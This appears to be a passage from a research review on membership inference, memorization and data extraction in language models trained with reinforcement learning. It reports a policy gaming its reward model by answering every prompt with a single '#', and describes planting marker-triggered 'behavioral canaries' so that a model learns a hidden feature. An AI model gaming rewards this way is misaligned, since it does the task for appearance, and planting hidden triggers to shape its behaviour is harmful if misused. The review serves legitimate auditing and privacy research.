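In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B using either SFT on written solutions or GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. They included 64 mathematics problems in the training data and held out 64 similar ones. An attack that used the loss on the written solutions to distinguish the training problems from the held-out ones had an AUC of 0.661 after one epoch of SFT and 0.908 after two. After a matching amount of GRPO, the AUC was 0.494, which is close to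 chance.

The GRPO model's accuracy still gave some evidence of which problems it had trained on. Before training, 14.1% of its attempts at the training problems were correct, compared with 13.2% at the held-out ones. After training, the figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. The gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9 points, and more than half of it comes from worse performance on the held-out problems.

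Membership tests designed for this kind of training do better. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the correctness and probabilities of each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Their test had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.84, while most likelihood-based attacks stayed below 0.60. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AUC was 0.88 on prompts where the model's success rate had changed or was still mixed, but only 0.53 on prompts that the model had always solved. A model learns almost nothing from such prompts under GRPO, so they could leave little trace.

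*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) and *LaRA* (2026) also found that standard detectors work poorly for reinforcement learning. The first gets better results by testing how fixed the model's reasoning has become, and the second by examining the model's internal activations.

Reinforcement learning can also leave exact training text in a model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted a PPO-trained reasoning model 100,000 times with only the opening of its chat format. Some of the questions it generated were exact copies of its training questions. The likelihood of some training questions had risen from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during training, although PPO is not designed to make the questions themselves more likely. The researchers do not know why this happened.

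The DeepMind study found much less memorization. Fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts were memorized after 70 epochs, even with the weakest KL penalty. The results are compatible because the DeepMind team measured how often a model could finish a prompt from its first half, while Barbero and colleagues searched many free samples for any copies.

The definition of a copy also affects how many examples count as memorized. In their work on SFT data, Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the extractable examples, because near-identical questions can differ in a few numbers or options. They compared texts by meaning. The DeepMind edit-distance test would miss many such cases, but matching by meaning can count too many examples. Without a control model, a common type of question can look memorized when the model has only learned the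 type.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models retained false statements they had generated during reinforcement learning, and that a KL penalty lowered the memorization scores by only 0.52 points on average. In RLHF, a comparison that raised the reward for a false answer could therefore lead the policy to memorize text that isn't in the comparison.

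### Influence without a copy

A test for copied examples can miss their combined influence on a policy. In the DeepMind study, Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to encourage the policy to memorize the reward model's data. The policy reproduced none of the examples and instead began to answer every prompt with a single "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The reward model had probably learned to reward comments, because they made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the full-example programs, all of which had good labels.

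Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, used this kind of influence to detect whether a company had trained on private documents. They placed a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, gave better feedback to answers that contained an unusual feature, such as a string of emoji. They trained 100 policies with reinforcement learning, half with access to the documents and half without. They then measured whether the marker made each policy more likely to produce the feature in answers about new documents.

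With markers in 1% of the data, the test had an AUC of 0.76. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 67% of the policies trained on the documents (interval 33% to 77%). The effect was weaker in the policies than in the reward models. It also came from many marked examples together, so a positive result indicates that a developer used this kind of data but cannot identify any one document or comparison.
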